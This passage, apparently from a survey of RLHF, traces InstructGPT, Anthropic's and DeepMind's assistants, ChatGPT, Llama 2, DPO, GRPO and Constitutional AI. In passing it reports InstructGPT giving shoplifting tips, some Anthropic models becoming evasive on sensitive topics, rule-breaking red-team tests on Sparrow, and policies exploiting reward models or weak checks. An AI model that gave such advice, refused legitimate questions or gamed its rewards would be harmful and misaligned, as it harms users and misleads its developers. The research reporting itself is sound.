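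OpenAI argued that the process mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, because it took so little training. This is plausible, and the sharp improvement from a few-shot prompt supports it, since a prompt can't teach the model anything lasting. Ouyang and colleagues also concluded that money was better spent on aligning existing models than on training larger ones, at least for the tasks OpenAI's customers brought. This mattered in practice to OpenAI, which had made InstructGPT models the default on its API by the time of the announcement, in versions trained by a slightly different method.

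### Whose preferences did the model learn?

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelance marketplace Upwork. It chose them with a screening test because the prompts could touch on sensitive subjects, which had rarely come up in the Reddit summaries. Candidates had to agree with the researchers about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better, with a rough threshold of 75 per cent. They also wrote answers to sensitive prompts and said which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge.

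Nineteen of the labellers answered an anonymous survey. About 22 per cent were Filipino, 22 per cent Bangladeshi and 17 per cent American. Three quarters were under 35, and nearly 90 per cent had a university degree. The sample was small, but the group was clearly much younger and better educated than the general public.

Labellers who produced the training data agreed with each other about 73 per cent of the time, close to the rate in the 2020 summarisation project. To save money, the researchers usually had only one person rank the answers to each prompt, so the reward model could not learn where people disagreed.

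OpenAI ran two tests to check whether the models had learned only the tastes of these labellers. In the first, it hired new labellers from the same two companies, without the screening test. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original labellers, and agreed with one another slightly more often, 77 per cent of the time. In the second, it divided its labellers into five groups and trained reward models on the choices of four groups at a time. The reward models predicted the training groups' choices with 72.4 per cent accuracy and the remaining group's with 69.6 per cent.

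These tests are good evidence that the result did not depend on the quirks of a few individuals. They provide little evidence about people who differ more widely from the labellers, since everyone involved was a contractor from the same sources, paid to work for the same company. The researchers wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases, so their preferences also shaped the labels. Customers' prompts influenced the outcome too, and for most of the project these customers came from a waiting list that had begun with OpenAI employees. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged all of this. They claimed to have aligned a model with a specific group of people for a specific use, but did not claim that this group was the right one.

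The labellers also applied different standards in training and evaluation. While producing the training data, they put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, the researchers told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in most tasks, saying this was what they really cared about. InstructGPT won its comparisons under this stricter standard, which makes the wins somewhat more impressive, but its reward model was trained on the more permissive one.

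When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, GPT-3 continued with a list of other questions, such as how to get away with murder. InstructGPT answered the question, suggesting switching bar codes, hiding goods in clothing and bribing an employee. The researchers had considered training the model to refuse such requests, but they feared it would also refuse harmless ones, and different applications would need different limits. They left refusals for later versions and described the model's willingness to follow harmful instructions as perhaps its greatest limitation.

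## Who carried the method to other laboratories and into products?

Twenty people wrote the InstructGPT paper, and only five of them had worked on any of the three earlier papers. But all five were among its nine primary authors, so people with experience of the method remained central to the project as the team grew. The table lists everyone who worked on at least two of the four papers.

| Researcher | 2017: robots and Atari | 2019: style and summaries | 2020: Reddit summaries | 2022: InstructGPT |
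|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dario Amodei | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| Jeff Wu | | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tom Brown | Yes | Yes | | |
| Jan Leike | Yes | | | Yes |
| Daniel Ziegler | | Yes | Yes | |
| Nisan Stiennon | | Yes | Yes | |
| Alec Radford | | Yes | Yes | |
| Long Ouyang | | | Yes | Yes |
| Ryan Lowe | | | Yes | Yes |

John Schulman, the lead author of the papers that introduced TRPO and PPO, joined the list in 2022.

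Two of OpenAI's safety teams did the later work. Stiennon and colleagues describe the 2020 paper as a project of the Reflection team, which Christiano led, and say they were motivated partly by longer-term concerns about misaligned AI. Lowe worked full-time on that project for most of its duration. By 2022 he and Leike led the Alignment team, which produced InstructGPT. OpenAI described InstructGPT's release as the first time the company had applied its alignment research to a product.

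By then several of these people had left OpenAI. Amodei and Brown had helped found Anthropic, an AI company, in 2021. A note in the paper by Ouyang and colleagues lists Amanda Askell at Anthropic and Christiano at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group he had founded. Geoffrey Irving, who worked on the 2019 paper, had moved to DeepMind. Anthropic and DeepMind each published a paper in 2022 on a dialogue model trained with human feedback, and people who had worked on the OpenAI papers co-wrote both.

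### Anthropic's assistants

Anthropic began with cheaper methods. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless, a standard that Ouyang's team borrowed for InstructGPT. They put a long prompt of sample conversations with a polite assistant in front of models of up to 52 billion parameters, then trained the models to behave as if the prompt were still there. If $C$ is the prompt, $p_0$ the original model and $p_\theta$ the new one, the loss is

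$$\text{loss}(\theta) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(y \mid C),\; p_\theta(y)\big)$$

They also compared models trained to imitate good answers with models trained on preferences, testing how well each could tell better answers from worse ones. The preference models did much better when the data ranked answers by quality, but the two kinds did about equally well when answers were simply right or wrong. This fits OpenAI's experience with summaries, which vary a great deal in quality. The team did no reinforcement learning in this paper.

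Anthropic applied the method in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Crowd workers held open-ended conversations with a model that offered two replies at each turn. For helpfulness, they asked for assistance and chose the more helpful reply. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful one, which the reward model then learned to score lower. Anthropic could balance the two aims by changing the mixture of the two datasets, whereas OpenAI's labellers had weighed both aims in a single ranking.

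The datasets conflicted, since refusing to answer is harmless but unhelpful. Some of Anthropic's models became evasive when asked about anything sensitive. The team's data collection contributed to this, because a worker who always picks the more harmful reply never shows the model what a good answer to a difficult question looks like.

Anthropic collected comparisons in three stages:

| Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
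|---|---|---|
| The model trained to imitate its prompted self | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The best of several replies, as scored by a reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Models trained with RLHF, updated about weekly for five weeks | 22,000 | 0 |

The last stage was a compromise between the continuous collection of 2019 and the large batches of 2020. To test whether fresh data helped, the team trained one policy on comparisons from the first stage and another on the same number drawn from all three stages. Crowd workers preferred the second policy. This supports the 2017 finding that people should keep giving feedback as the policy changes, although the second policy also benefited from comparisons between better replies.

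The crowd workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent in OpenAI's summarisation project. The comparison is loose because the texts were so different, but it suggests the method can work without the close supervision OpenAI gave its labellers. Anthropic also found less of an alignment tax. RLHF lowered its small models' scores on standard language tests, but raised the scores of its models with 13 and 52 billion parameters when the prompt contained no worked examples. Anthropic later replaced the human labels for harmlessness with a model's judgements, a method it called Constitutional AI.

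### Sparrow and its rules

DeepMind split up the labellers' judgement further. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, with Irving as the last author, trained a dialogue model called Sparrow from Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter language model. They wrote 23 rules for Sparrow, such as not making threats and not claiming to be human.

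People gave two kinds of feedback. Some compared several replies and chose the best. Others received one rule, tried to trick Sparrow into breaking it, then judged whether it had. The team trained one reward model on the preferences and another to estimate the probability that a reply broke a given rule. They used both to reward the policy.

The rule model can assess whether a reply contains a threat without comparing it to another reply, whereas a comparison only identifies the better of two replies, even when both are terrible. The rule model also assesses each rule separately, so developers can see which rule the language model tends to break. They can't learn this from a low preference score alone.

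Sparrow could search the web with Google and show the judge a passage in support of its answer. A judge can check a claim against a passage without knowing the subject, so this was a small step towards the assisted judging that Irving and Leike had proposed in 2018. On factual questions, people found Sparrow's answers plausible and supported by the evidence 78 per cent of the time. People who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded 8 per cent of the time, about a third as often as with a version of Chinchilla that was only given a prompt. DeepMind published Sparrow as research and did not turn it into a product.

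### Which OpenAI models used reinforcement learning?

OpenAI had been selling instruction-following models since before the InstructGPT paper, and many people assumed that it had trained them as the paper described. A footnote to the January 2022 announcement mentioned a "similar but slightly different" training method and promised a publication about it. The details emerged in late November 2022, when OpenAI put a list of its models online, the "Model index for researchers". It later took the page down, but Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, recorded its contents:

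| Model | Starting point | Training on human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | GPT-3 | Fine-tuning on demonstrations and top-rated samples |
| text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002, a model trained on text and code | Fine-tuning on demonstrations and top-rated samples |
| text-davinci-003 | An improved version of text-davinci-002 | PPO with a reward model |

*Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) gives the same account of the last two. So for most of 2022, customers who used text-davinci-001 or text-davinci-002 were using a model that OpenAI had not trained with reinforcement learning.

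OpenAI called the fine-tuning method FeedME, short for "Feedback Made Easy". Labellers rated samples from 1 to 7, and the model learned to imitate those with a perfect 7 along with human demonstrations. Leaving the demonstrations aside, a model that imitated the chosen samples perfectly would give each text the probability

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\rho(y \mid x)\,p_7(x, y)$$

Here $\rho$ stands for the earlier models that wrote the samples, and $p_7$ is the chance that a labeller gives the text a 7. Suppose that the earlier models write one text 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent of the time, and that labellers give the first a 7 in 5 per cent of cases and the second a 7 in 50 per cent. Multiplying the two rates for each text gives weights of 0.045 and 0.05, so the new model would write the second text about 53 per cent of the time.

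The formula has the same form as the best policy under a KL penalty, with $p_7$ in place of $e^{r/\beta}$, so the two methods can push a model in a similar direction. But FeedME has no reward model whose errors the policy could exploit. It also discards both texts rated 6 and texts rated 1, so it doesn't use the difference between them.

The confusion also affected research. An essay originally titled *Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF* described text-davinci-002's tendency to give nearly the same answer repeatedly. The observations still held, but the model had not been trained with RLHF. In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, the author admitted to having discussed the essay's subject for months with dozens of people, none of whom pointed this out.

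RLHF may still have contributed indirectly to text-davinci-002. When the author asked which models had written the top-rated samples, Leike answered that they were a mix of previously trained models, with probably very few samples from base models. If some of those models had gone through RLHF, FeedME could have trained text-davinci-002 to imitate them, but Leike did not say how OpenAI had trained them.

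### What did the switch to PPO change?

OpenAI released text-davinci-003 on 28 November 2022. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* compared it with text-davinci-002. The new model was over 30 per cent more accurate at classifying 250 Yelp reviews as positive, negative or neutral when the prompt had no examples. With four examples it was slightly worse, at 87.2 per cent against 91.6. It was much better at writing rhyming verse. Its summaries of 60 Wikipedia introductions were about 65 per cent longer, and when the prompt asked for a single sentence, the average length rose from 23 words to 42. Scale AI had helped to supply the feedback and was advertising its own testing software, so it had an interest in showing an improvement.

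Ye and colleagues, who had no such interest, found less benefit. On nine kinds of language task with fixed answers, text-davinci-003 did about as well as its predecessor on most and worse on two, classifying sentiment and judging whether two sentences mean the same. They concluded that RLHF makes answers more like a person's without directly making the model more capable. They did not test open-ended writing, which made up most of what OpenAI's customers wanted and is where training on human preferences should help most.

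Neither comparison isolates the effect of PPO, because OpenAI didn't disclose what else had changed between the two models. A commenter on the mode-collapse update suggested comparing GPT-3, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 systematically, but another replied that outsiders couldn't know what data each model was trained on. OpenAI withdrew all three on 4 January 2024, according to its *GPT-4 API general availability*.

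### ChatGPT

ChatGPT followed two days after text-davinci-003. OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT* (2022), states that the company used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with small differences in how it collected the data. It started from a model in the GPT-3.5 series and trained it in three stages:

1. Human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model to help them. OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data, which it had converted into dialogue, and fine-tuned the model on the result.
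2. OpenAI took conversations between trainers and the chatbot, picked a message the model had written and generated several alternatives. Trainers ranked them, and a reward model learned from the rankings.
3. PPO trained the chatbot on the reward model's scores. OpenAI repeated the process several times.

ChatGPT was therefore a product trained with the full RLHF method. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of trainers, conversations or comparisons, or any results for the chatbot before reinforcement learning, so readers can't tell from it how much of ChatGPT's appeal came from RLHF and how much from the newer base model, the dialogue format or free access. OpenAI did acknowledge that ChatGPT was often too wordy, a familiar fault that it attributed to overoptimisation and to trainers who preferred longer answers.

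### Data, code and the details that papers leave out

Outside researchers could learn the method from the papers, but running it was harder. In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues released some of their labels, along with code that worked only with the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and only when all the labels were collected before training. A year later Stiennon's team released 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries, and in 2022 Anthropic published its helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. These last two datasets spared other researchers the most expensive part of the work, collecting comparisons, and became standard material for testing new methods.

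In their 2024 reproduction of the summarisation work, Huang and colleagues listed over 20 details that someone repeating it would need to get right. One concerns dropout, a common technique that switches off random parts of a network during training to prevent overfitting. PPO limits each update by looking at the ratio

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

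which compares a token's probability under the policy now with its probability when the policy wrote it. Before the first update these are the same network, so the ratio should be exactly 1. With dropout, the network might give the token 0.30 the first time and 0.27 the second. The ratio is then 0.9 although the policy has learned nothing, and the KL penalty becomes unreliable for the same reason. Huang's team turned dropout off, as OpenAI had in 2019.

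The choice of padding token also determines whether the model learns to stop. Texts in a batch must have the same length, so a program pads the short ones with a token that training ignores. Many programmers use the end-of-text token for this. Training then also ignores the token that marks the real end of each summary, and the model often keeps writing until it hits the length limit.

The reward model's score also has to be read at the last token, because the network produces a number at every token but only the last is trained to be a score. In one example, a summary that ended "leave me alone?" scored 0.65 at the end-of-text token and −1.83 at the word "alone", two tokens earlier. A program that used the earlier number would have treated an acceptable summary as a bad one.

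Some of these details were available only in OpenAI's code. For example, the 2020 paper misprints the spread of the random initial weights in the reward model's final layer, and Huang's team found the correct value in the released program. With the details settled, the team could use one learning rate for all three stages and every model size, whereas OpenAI had searched for a good value at each stage.

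### Llama 2

Meta published the fullest account from a large company. In *Llama 2* (2023), Touvron, Martin and colleagues described how they had trained chat models of up to 70 billion parameters, which anyone could download under Meta's licence. They had found that a small number of good demonstrations worked better than millions from public datasets, so they used 27,540. They also used about 1.4 million comparisons that they had collected themselves.

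Like Anthropic, Meta collected separate data for helpfulness and safety, but it trained a separate reward model on each. Labellers also recorded whether the chosen answer was significantly better, better, slightly better or about the same, and the loss took this into account:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l) - m\big)$$

The margin $m$ is larger when the labeller sees a bigger difference between the two answers. If the preferred answer scores 1 point higher, the loss is 0.31 with no margin and 0.69 with a margin of 1, so training pushes the scores of clearly different answers further apart. This partly fixes a weakness that Ibarz and colleagues had noticed in the Atari experiments, where labellers could not indicate how much better one clip was than the other.

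Meta collected comparisons in weekly batches and trained five successive versions of the chat model. For the first four, it generated several answers to each prompt, kept the one with the highest reward and fine-tuned the model on those answers. This was much like FeedME, with a reward model in place of the labeller. Meta added PPO only for the last version. It released the finished models but not the comparisons, so others could study and build on the models but could not repeat the training.

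### The firms that supplied the labels

The demand for comparisons created work for companies that recruit and manage labellers. In 2019 Scale AI provided a nearly automatic service to OpenAI, whose program sent it a prompt with four texts and received a number from 0 to 3. The researchers explained what they wanted through written instructions and about 100 worked examples. From 2020 OpenAI supervised its labellers itself. It recruited those for the Reddit summaries through Scale AI, Upwork and Lionbridge, another labelling company.

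Scale AI claimed in its own marketing that it partnered with OpenAI to provide the feedback for text-davinci-003, which is consistent with what OpenAI's papers report about earlier models. Anthropic recruited its crowd workers through Upwork and Amazon Mechanical Turk. Meta bought labels from outside suppliers and found that the choice of supplier could markedly affect the finished model, even when they all worked on the same task.

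## Which parts of the method did later work keep, and which did it replace?

Meta's Llama 2 still used learned rewards and, in its final version, PPO. Developers had already dropped other parts of the 2017 method, and many later replaced the reward model, the human judge or the preference itself. The table compares the four papers with current practice. In its last column, DPO stands for direct preference optimisation, which skips reinforcement learning, and GRPO for group relative policy optimisation, a relative of PPO that needs less computation.

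| Component | 2017 | 2019 | 2020 | 2022 | Current practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Two clips | Best of four texts | Two summaries | Ranking of four to nine answers | Pairs judged by people or models; often a check instead for maths and code |
| Ensemble | Three reward models | No | No | No | One reward model or none |
| Active queries | Chosen by disagreement | No | No | No | Not part of DPO or GRPO |
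| Online labels | Yes | Yes, for summaries | Large batches | Mostly on supervised models' answers | A fixed dataset, or automatic labels on new answers |
| Supervised start | No | Not for the main models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| KL penalty | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Built into DPO, optional in GRPO |
| Algorithm | TRPO, A2C | PPO | PPO | PPO | DPO, GRPO or PPO |

Later work dropped the ensemble and the active queries early, because choosing queries by how much the ensemble disagreed had not reliably helped Christiano and colleagues or the 2018 Atari team.

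Comparisons and the Bradley-Terry formula have lasted better, and the formula is still central to DPO. Some newer methods don't use pairs of responses. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, describes one called KTO that learns from responses individually labelled good or bad, much like the key presses in TAMER.

### Training on the comparisons directly

The derivation of DPO starts from the best policy under a KL penalty, where $\rho$ is again the reference model:

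$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\rho(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

RLHF starts from a fitted score $r$ and uses reinforcement learning to approach $\pi^*$. It can't simply calculate $\pi^*$, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible text. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used the formula in the other direction. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the score for which a given policy would be the best one:

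$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

This still contains $Z(x)$. But the Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two scores, and both texts answer the same prompt, so the last term is the same for each and cancels:

$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\rho(y_w \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\rho(y_l \mid x)}$$

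Everything on the right is a probability that a language model can compute. The remaining step is to put the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$ and fit it to people's choices with the usual cross-entropy loss:

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\rho(y_w \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\rho(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

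This is the loss for training a reward model, except that the policy's own probabilities supply the score.

The earlier example with two possible texts shows this cancellation. The reference model gave the texts probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their scores were 0 and 1, and with $\beta = 0.5$ the best policy wrote the second text 45 per cent of the time. Calculating the scores from that policy gives $0.5 \times \ln(0.549/0.9) \approx -0.25$ for the first text and $0.5 \times \ln(0.451/0.1) \approx 0.75$ for the second. Both are about 0.25 too low because the calculation omits $\beta\log Z$, but this term is the same for both texts, so the difference between their scores is still exactly 1.

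The missing term does no harm because, as Rafailov and colleagues prove, two rewards that differ only by an amount depending on the prompt produce the same preferences and the same best policy. They also prove that each family of such rewards contains exactly one that a policy can express in this way, provided the reference model gives every text some probability. So DPO can represent any reward that could be inferred from comparisons.

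Training on each pair makes the preferred text more likely and the rejected one less likely. The size of the update is proportional to the probability that the policy's implied scores assign to the wrong choice. This probability starts at 0.5 for every pair, because the policy is initially identical to the reference model, and shrinks as the policy learns to order the pair correctly. The researchers found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

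Changing a text's score takes a large change in the text's probability. With $\beta = 0.1$, a gap of 1 between two texts' scores means that the odds between them have shifted by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so if each text has 50 tokens, changing each token's probability by about 10 per cent is enough to produce this shift.

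DPO uses only the policy and a fixed reference model, with no separate reward model or value network. Training also doesn't require generating text from the policy, and that generation is usually the slow part of PPO.

DPO's first results were good, though the models had at most 6 billion parameters. On the Reddit posts from the 2020 project, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human references 61 per cent of the time and PPO's 57 per cent. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58 per cent of the time. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO won 36 per cent of comparisons with the references and PPO won 26 per cent.

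The dialogue test gave weaker evidence about how DPO compares with PPO. The public PPO model that Rafailov and colleagues tried did no better than its base model, so they compared DPO with choosing the best of 128 answers, and the two did about equally well. PPO also depends heavily on tuning, so a new method tends to do well in comparisons where its inventors run PPO.

### What the loss leaves out

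The DPO loss depends only on the two texts in each pair, so it does not directly control the probability of any other text. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) illustrates the danger with an example of three possible answers, where the comparisons cover only the first two and prefer the first. A policy that gives the three answers probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 minimises the loss because it never writes the second answer, yet it nearly always writes the third. The reference model in the example never writes the third answer, so PPO's penalty would rule this policy out.

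The example is artificial, but a milder version can occur in practice. Because the loss depends only on the ratio between the two texts, the probability of both can fall while the gap between them grows. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) trained models to turn requests about sound into equaliser settings in a fixed format. With a low $\beta$, DPO on a fixed dataset stopped producing the format reliably. GRPO avoided this failure because the policy lost a point whenever one of its own outputs broke the format. This is only one narrow task, but the failure resembles the endless Pong rallies of 2017, which occurred when all the labels were collected at the start.

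### Is reinforcement learning worth the trouble?

A developer can also keep the reward model and drop reinforcement learning. OpenAI did this with WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that answered questions by searching the web. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) had the model write 64 answers to each question and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. People preferred these answers to those of human demonstrators 56 per cent of the time. Choosing among 64 answers also improved the answers more than reinforcement learning did. The drawback is that the model has to write 64 answers to every question for as long as it is in use, whereas reinforcement learning does most of its computation once, during training.

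Other researchers kept reinforcement learning but dropped PPO's value network. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) describes REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), a variant of REINFORCE, the plainest policy-gradient method, which dates from 1992. RLOO draws several answers to the same prompt and compares each with the average of the others:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

Each answer's advantage is its score minus the average score of the other answers to the same prompt. If four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 0, the first gets an advantage of 1 and each of the others gets about −0.33. This removes the need for a value network, which in many setups is as large as the policy, but it requires generating several answers per prompt.

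Whether PPO's extra work produces a better model than DPO depends on the comparison. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained the same 13-billion-parameter model with both methods on five preference datasets and tested the results on 11 benchmarks. PPO scored higher on every dataset, but by only 0.7 points on average. It scored 2.9 points higher than DPO in coding and 1.3 higher in reasoning, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. It also averaged 2.3 points higher in safety, but only because of one dataset, and across the other four it scored slightly lower than DPO.

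The choice of data mattered far more than the choice between PPO and DPO. When Ivison and colleagues trained with DPO on each of 14 datasets, the average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, compared with 56.8 before preference training. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), an overview of these methods, estimates that PPO costs four to eight times as much as the direct methods. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) reports that in earlier comparisons PPO generally did better on human preferences, but only with additional techniques such as very large batches.

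Much of this advantage may come from fresh data rather than from PPO's way of using it. Working at Meta, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) separated the two effects in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* by running DPO on answers the current policy had just written. A program checked the answers to maths problems. For ordinary chatbot requests, a reward model scored the answers, and DPO trained on the best and the worst. All runs started from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

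| Training | Maths problems solved (Math500) | Win rate on chatbot requests (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 32.0% |
| DPO on answers written beforehand | 53.7% | 39.4% |
| DPO, with the writing model updated every 10 steps | 57.2% | 61.1% |
| DPO, with the writing model updated every step | 58.7% | 62.8% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 59.1% |

The win rates come from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and are corrected for length. Using fresh answers made a large difference, while the choice between DPO and GRPO made very little. The answers didn't have to be completely fresh. On maths, the model that wrote the answers could be updated every 100 steps and training worked as well as when it was updated at every step.

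This agrees with the 2017 finding that feedback must continue while the policy learns. It also removes part of DPO's advantage, because the new answers must be judged, and for ordinary requests a reward model did the judging. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) also found that an explicit reward model accounts for a substantial part of the gap between training on a fixed dataset and training in rounds.

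The ranking of methods may also depend on model size. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, ran about 240 training runs with shared code, mostly on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. At 1.5 billion parameters, a model trained with a form of GRPO solved 58.0 per cent of the problems, compared with 54.4 per cent for imitation of correct solutions and 49.1 per cent for DPO. At 7 billion parameters, DPO reached 83.9 per cent and imitation 76.4 per cent. Li didn't run GRPO at that size, so the study shows its lead only in smaller models.

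Li also tested 19 modifications of DPO that other researchers had proposed. After a correction for the number of comparisons, none did significantly better than the original, and one, SimPO, did significantly worse. With five runs each, such a strict test can miss real gains, and even the best variant, which scored about 4 points above DPO, was not significantly better. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on the benchmark results in the paper that introduces a method. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* recommends SimPO as the default, but in Li's experiments it was the worst of the main preference methods at 1.5 billion parameters and the best at 7 billion.

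### Models as judges

Anthropic had replaced its human labels for harmlessness before DPO existed. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wanted an assistant that would decline harmful requests without becoming evasive. They wrote a short list of principles, which they called a constitution, and used it twice:

1. The model answers a harmful request, criticises its own answer in the light of a principle, and rewrites it. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers.
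2. The fine-tuned model writes pairs of answers to harmful requests. A second model reads each pair together with a principle and gives a probability that one answer is better. A reward model learns from these probabilities, and reinforcement learning proceeds as before.

In Constitutional AI, people still compared responses for helpfulness, while a model compared them for harmlessness using written rules. The reward model learned from both sets of comparisons. Crowd workers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than Anthropic's earlier RLHF models at a similar level of helpfulness. For harmlessness, people write a page of rules that others can read and dispute, instead of making thousands of separate judgements. But the model has to interpret those rules, and its mistakes are as systematic as any habit that labellers share.

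How well a language model can replace people as a judge depends on the question. Rafailov and colleagues asked GPT-4 to compare summaries that people had also compared. Measured by agreement with people, GPT-4 was about as good a judge as another person. When the two summaries came from closely matched models, GPT-4 agreed with people 67 per cent of the time, and people agreed with each other 65 per cent of the time. When one model was much worse, GPT-4 agreed with people 85 per cent of the time, and people agreed with each other 87 per cent of the time.

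However, the result depended on the prompt's wording. When asked only which summary better covered the important points, GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries over PPO's 47 per cent of the time. When also asked which was more concise, it chose DPO's 54 per cent of the time, closer to the 58 per cent for human judges. With the first prompt, GPT-4 favoured longer, more repetitive summaries often enough to change which method won. High agreement on individual pairs can therefore hide a consistent bias, which a policy would exploit during training.

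Ivison and colleagues compared human and AI labels as training data. The best of their 14 datasets, UltraFeedback, consists of answers that a model had rated separately on several qualities, and training on it raised the average score from 56.8 to 61.0. The best human dataset, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, raised it to 58.1. These datasets also differ in their prompts and answers, so two datasets from a single project, AlpacaFarm, allow a closer comparison. Training on GPT-4's labels led to a score of 56.9, only slightly higher than the 56.2 from human labels, although GPT-4 had labelled twice as many pairs.

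The question put to the judge may matter more than whether the judge is a person. Training on HelpSteer's 9,270 examples, in which people rated several qualities separately, worked as well as training on 158,530 examples from Anthropic's dataset. Human choices can also teach a model behavior that its developer doesn't want. Training on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers compare chatbots, lowered the model's safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with the 2023 votes and to 58.1 with the 2024 votes. Ivison and colleagues inferred that the volunteers generally preferred more toxic answers.

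AI feedback still depends on people, but less directly. The judges are usually models already trained to follow instructions with human feedback, so earlier labellers' preferences, including their mistakes, can pass into the new labels. The measurements are also partly circular, because a GPT-4 model judges part of the benchmarks on which GPT-4's labels do well.

### Checking the answer instead

Some tasks do not need human preferences because a program can check the result. It can compare the answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or run code on a set of tests, and give a "verifiable reward" of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The policy then has no learned model of human judgement to exploit, although it can still exploit a weak test.

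GRPO suits such rewards. Like RLOO, it has no value network. The policy writes a group of $N$ answers to the same problem, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r_j$$

If one of four answers is correct, it gets an advantage of 0.75 and the other three get −0.25. These are RLOO's values multiplied by $(N-1)/N$, so in this form GRPO differs from RLOO only in the scale of the advantage and in keeping PPO's limit on the size of each update. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that problem, so the problems can't be too easy or too hard.

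The original GRPO also divides by the spread of the group's rewards. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) presents a GRPO loss that also divides each answer's contribution by its length, which weakens the update for each token of a long answer. Lanchantin and colleagues left that division out because it can bias training and had made their runs less stable.

Dropping the value network seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. *AgentArk* (2026) used the same fixed reward model to train models with PPO and with GRPO, which has no value network. PPO did better in most cases, but always by less than a point, and GRPO needed considerably less computation.

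In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a pretrained model with GRPO alone, without supervised fine-tuning first. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct and in the required format. During training, the model began to write much longer chains of reasoning, and its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. The researchers avoided learned rewards for these tasks because they had found that the policy could exploit them in long training runs.

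Even within mathematics, the check covers only some problems. Lanchantin and colleagues removed every problem that asked for a proof, because a program can't verify a proof by matching an answer. They also removed multiple-choice questions, where a model can earn the reward by guessing. Checking the remaining problems still required software that could recognise 2/4, 1/2 and 0.5 as the same answer. Part of what a policy learns from such a check may be how to format its answers. In Li's tests, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 62.9 per cent when the program searched its text for the answer, but 10.7 per cent when the answer had to be in the expected form.

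Open-ended writing has nothing comparable to check. Two good replies to a request for advice may have no sentence in common, so matching a reply against a reference would have the same problem as ROUGE. Checkable properties such as length or format are only a small part of what makes a reply good. Training for open-ended writing therefore still usually relies on a learned reward.

Skill at one kind of task didn't carry over to the other in Lanchantin's experiments. Training on maths alone raised the win rate on chatbot requests only from 32.0 to 36.2 per cent. Training on chatbot requests alone raised it to 62.8 per cent but cut the share of maths problems solved from 47.4 to 35.0 per cent. A single run that mixed both kinds of prompt in each batch, using the check for maths and the reward model for chatbot requests, kept nearly all the benefit of each reward. The resulting model solved 57.3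 per cent of the problems and won 65.6 per cent of the comparisons.

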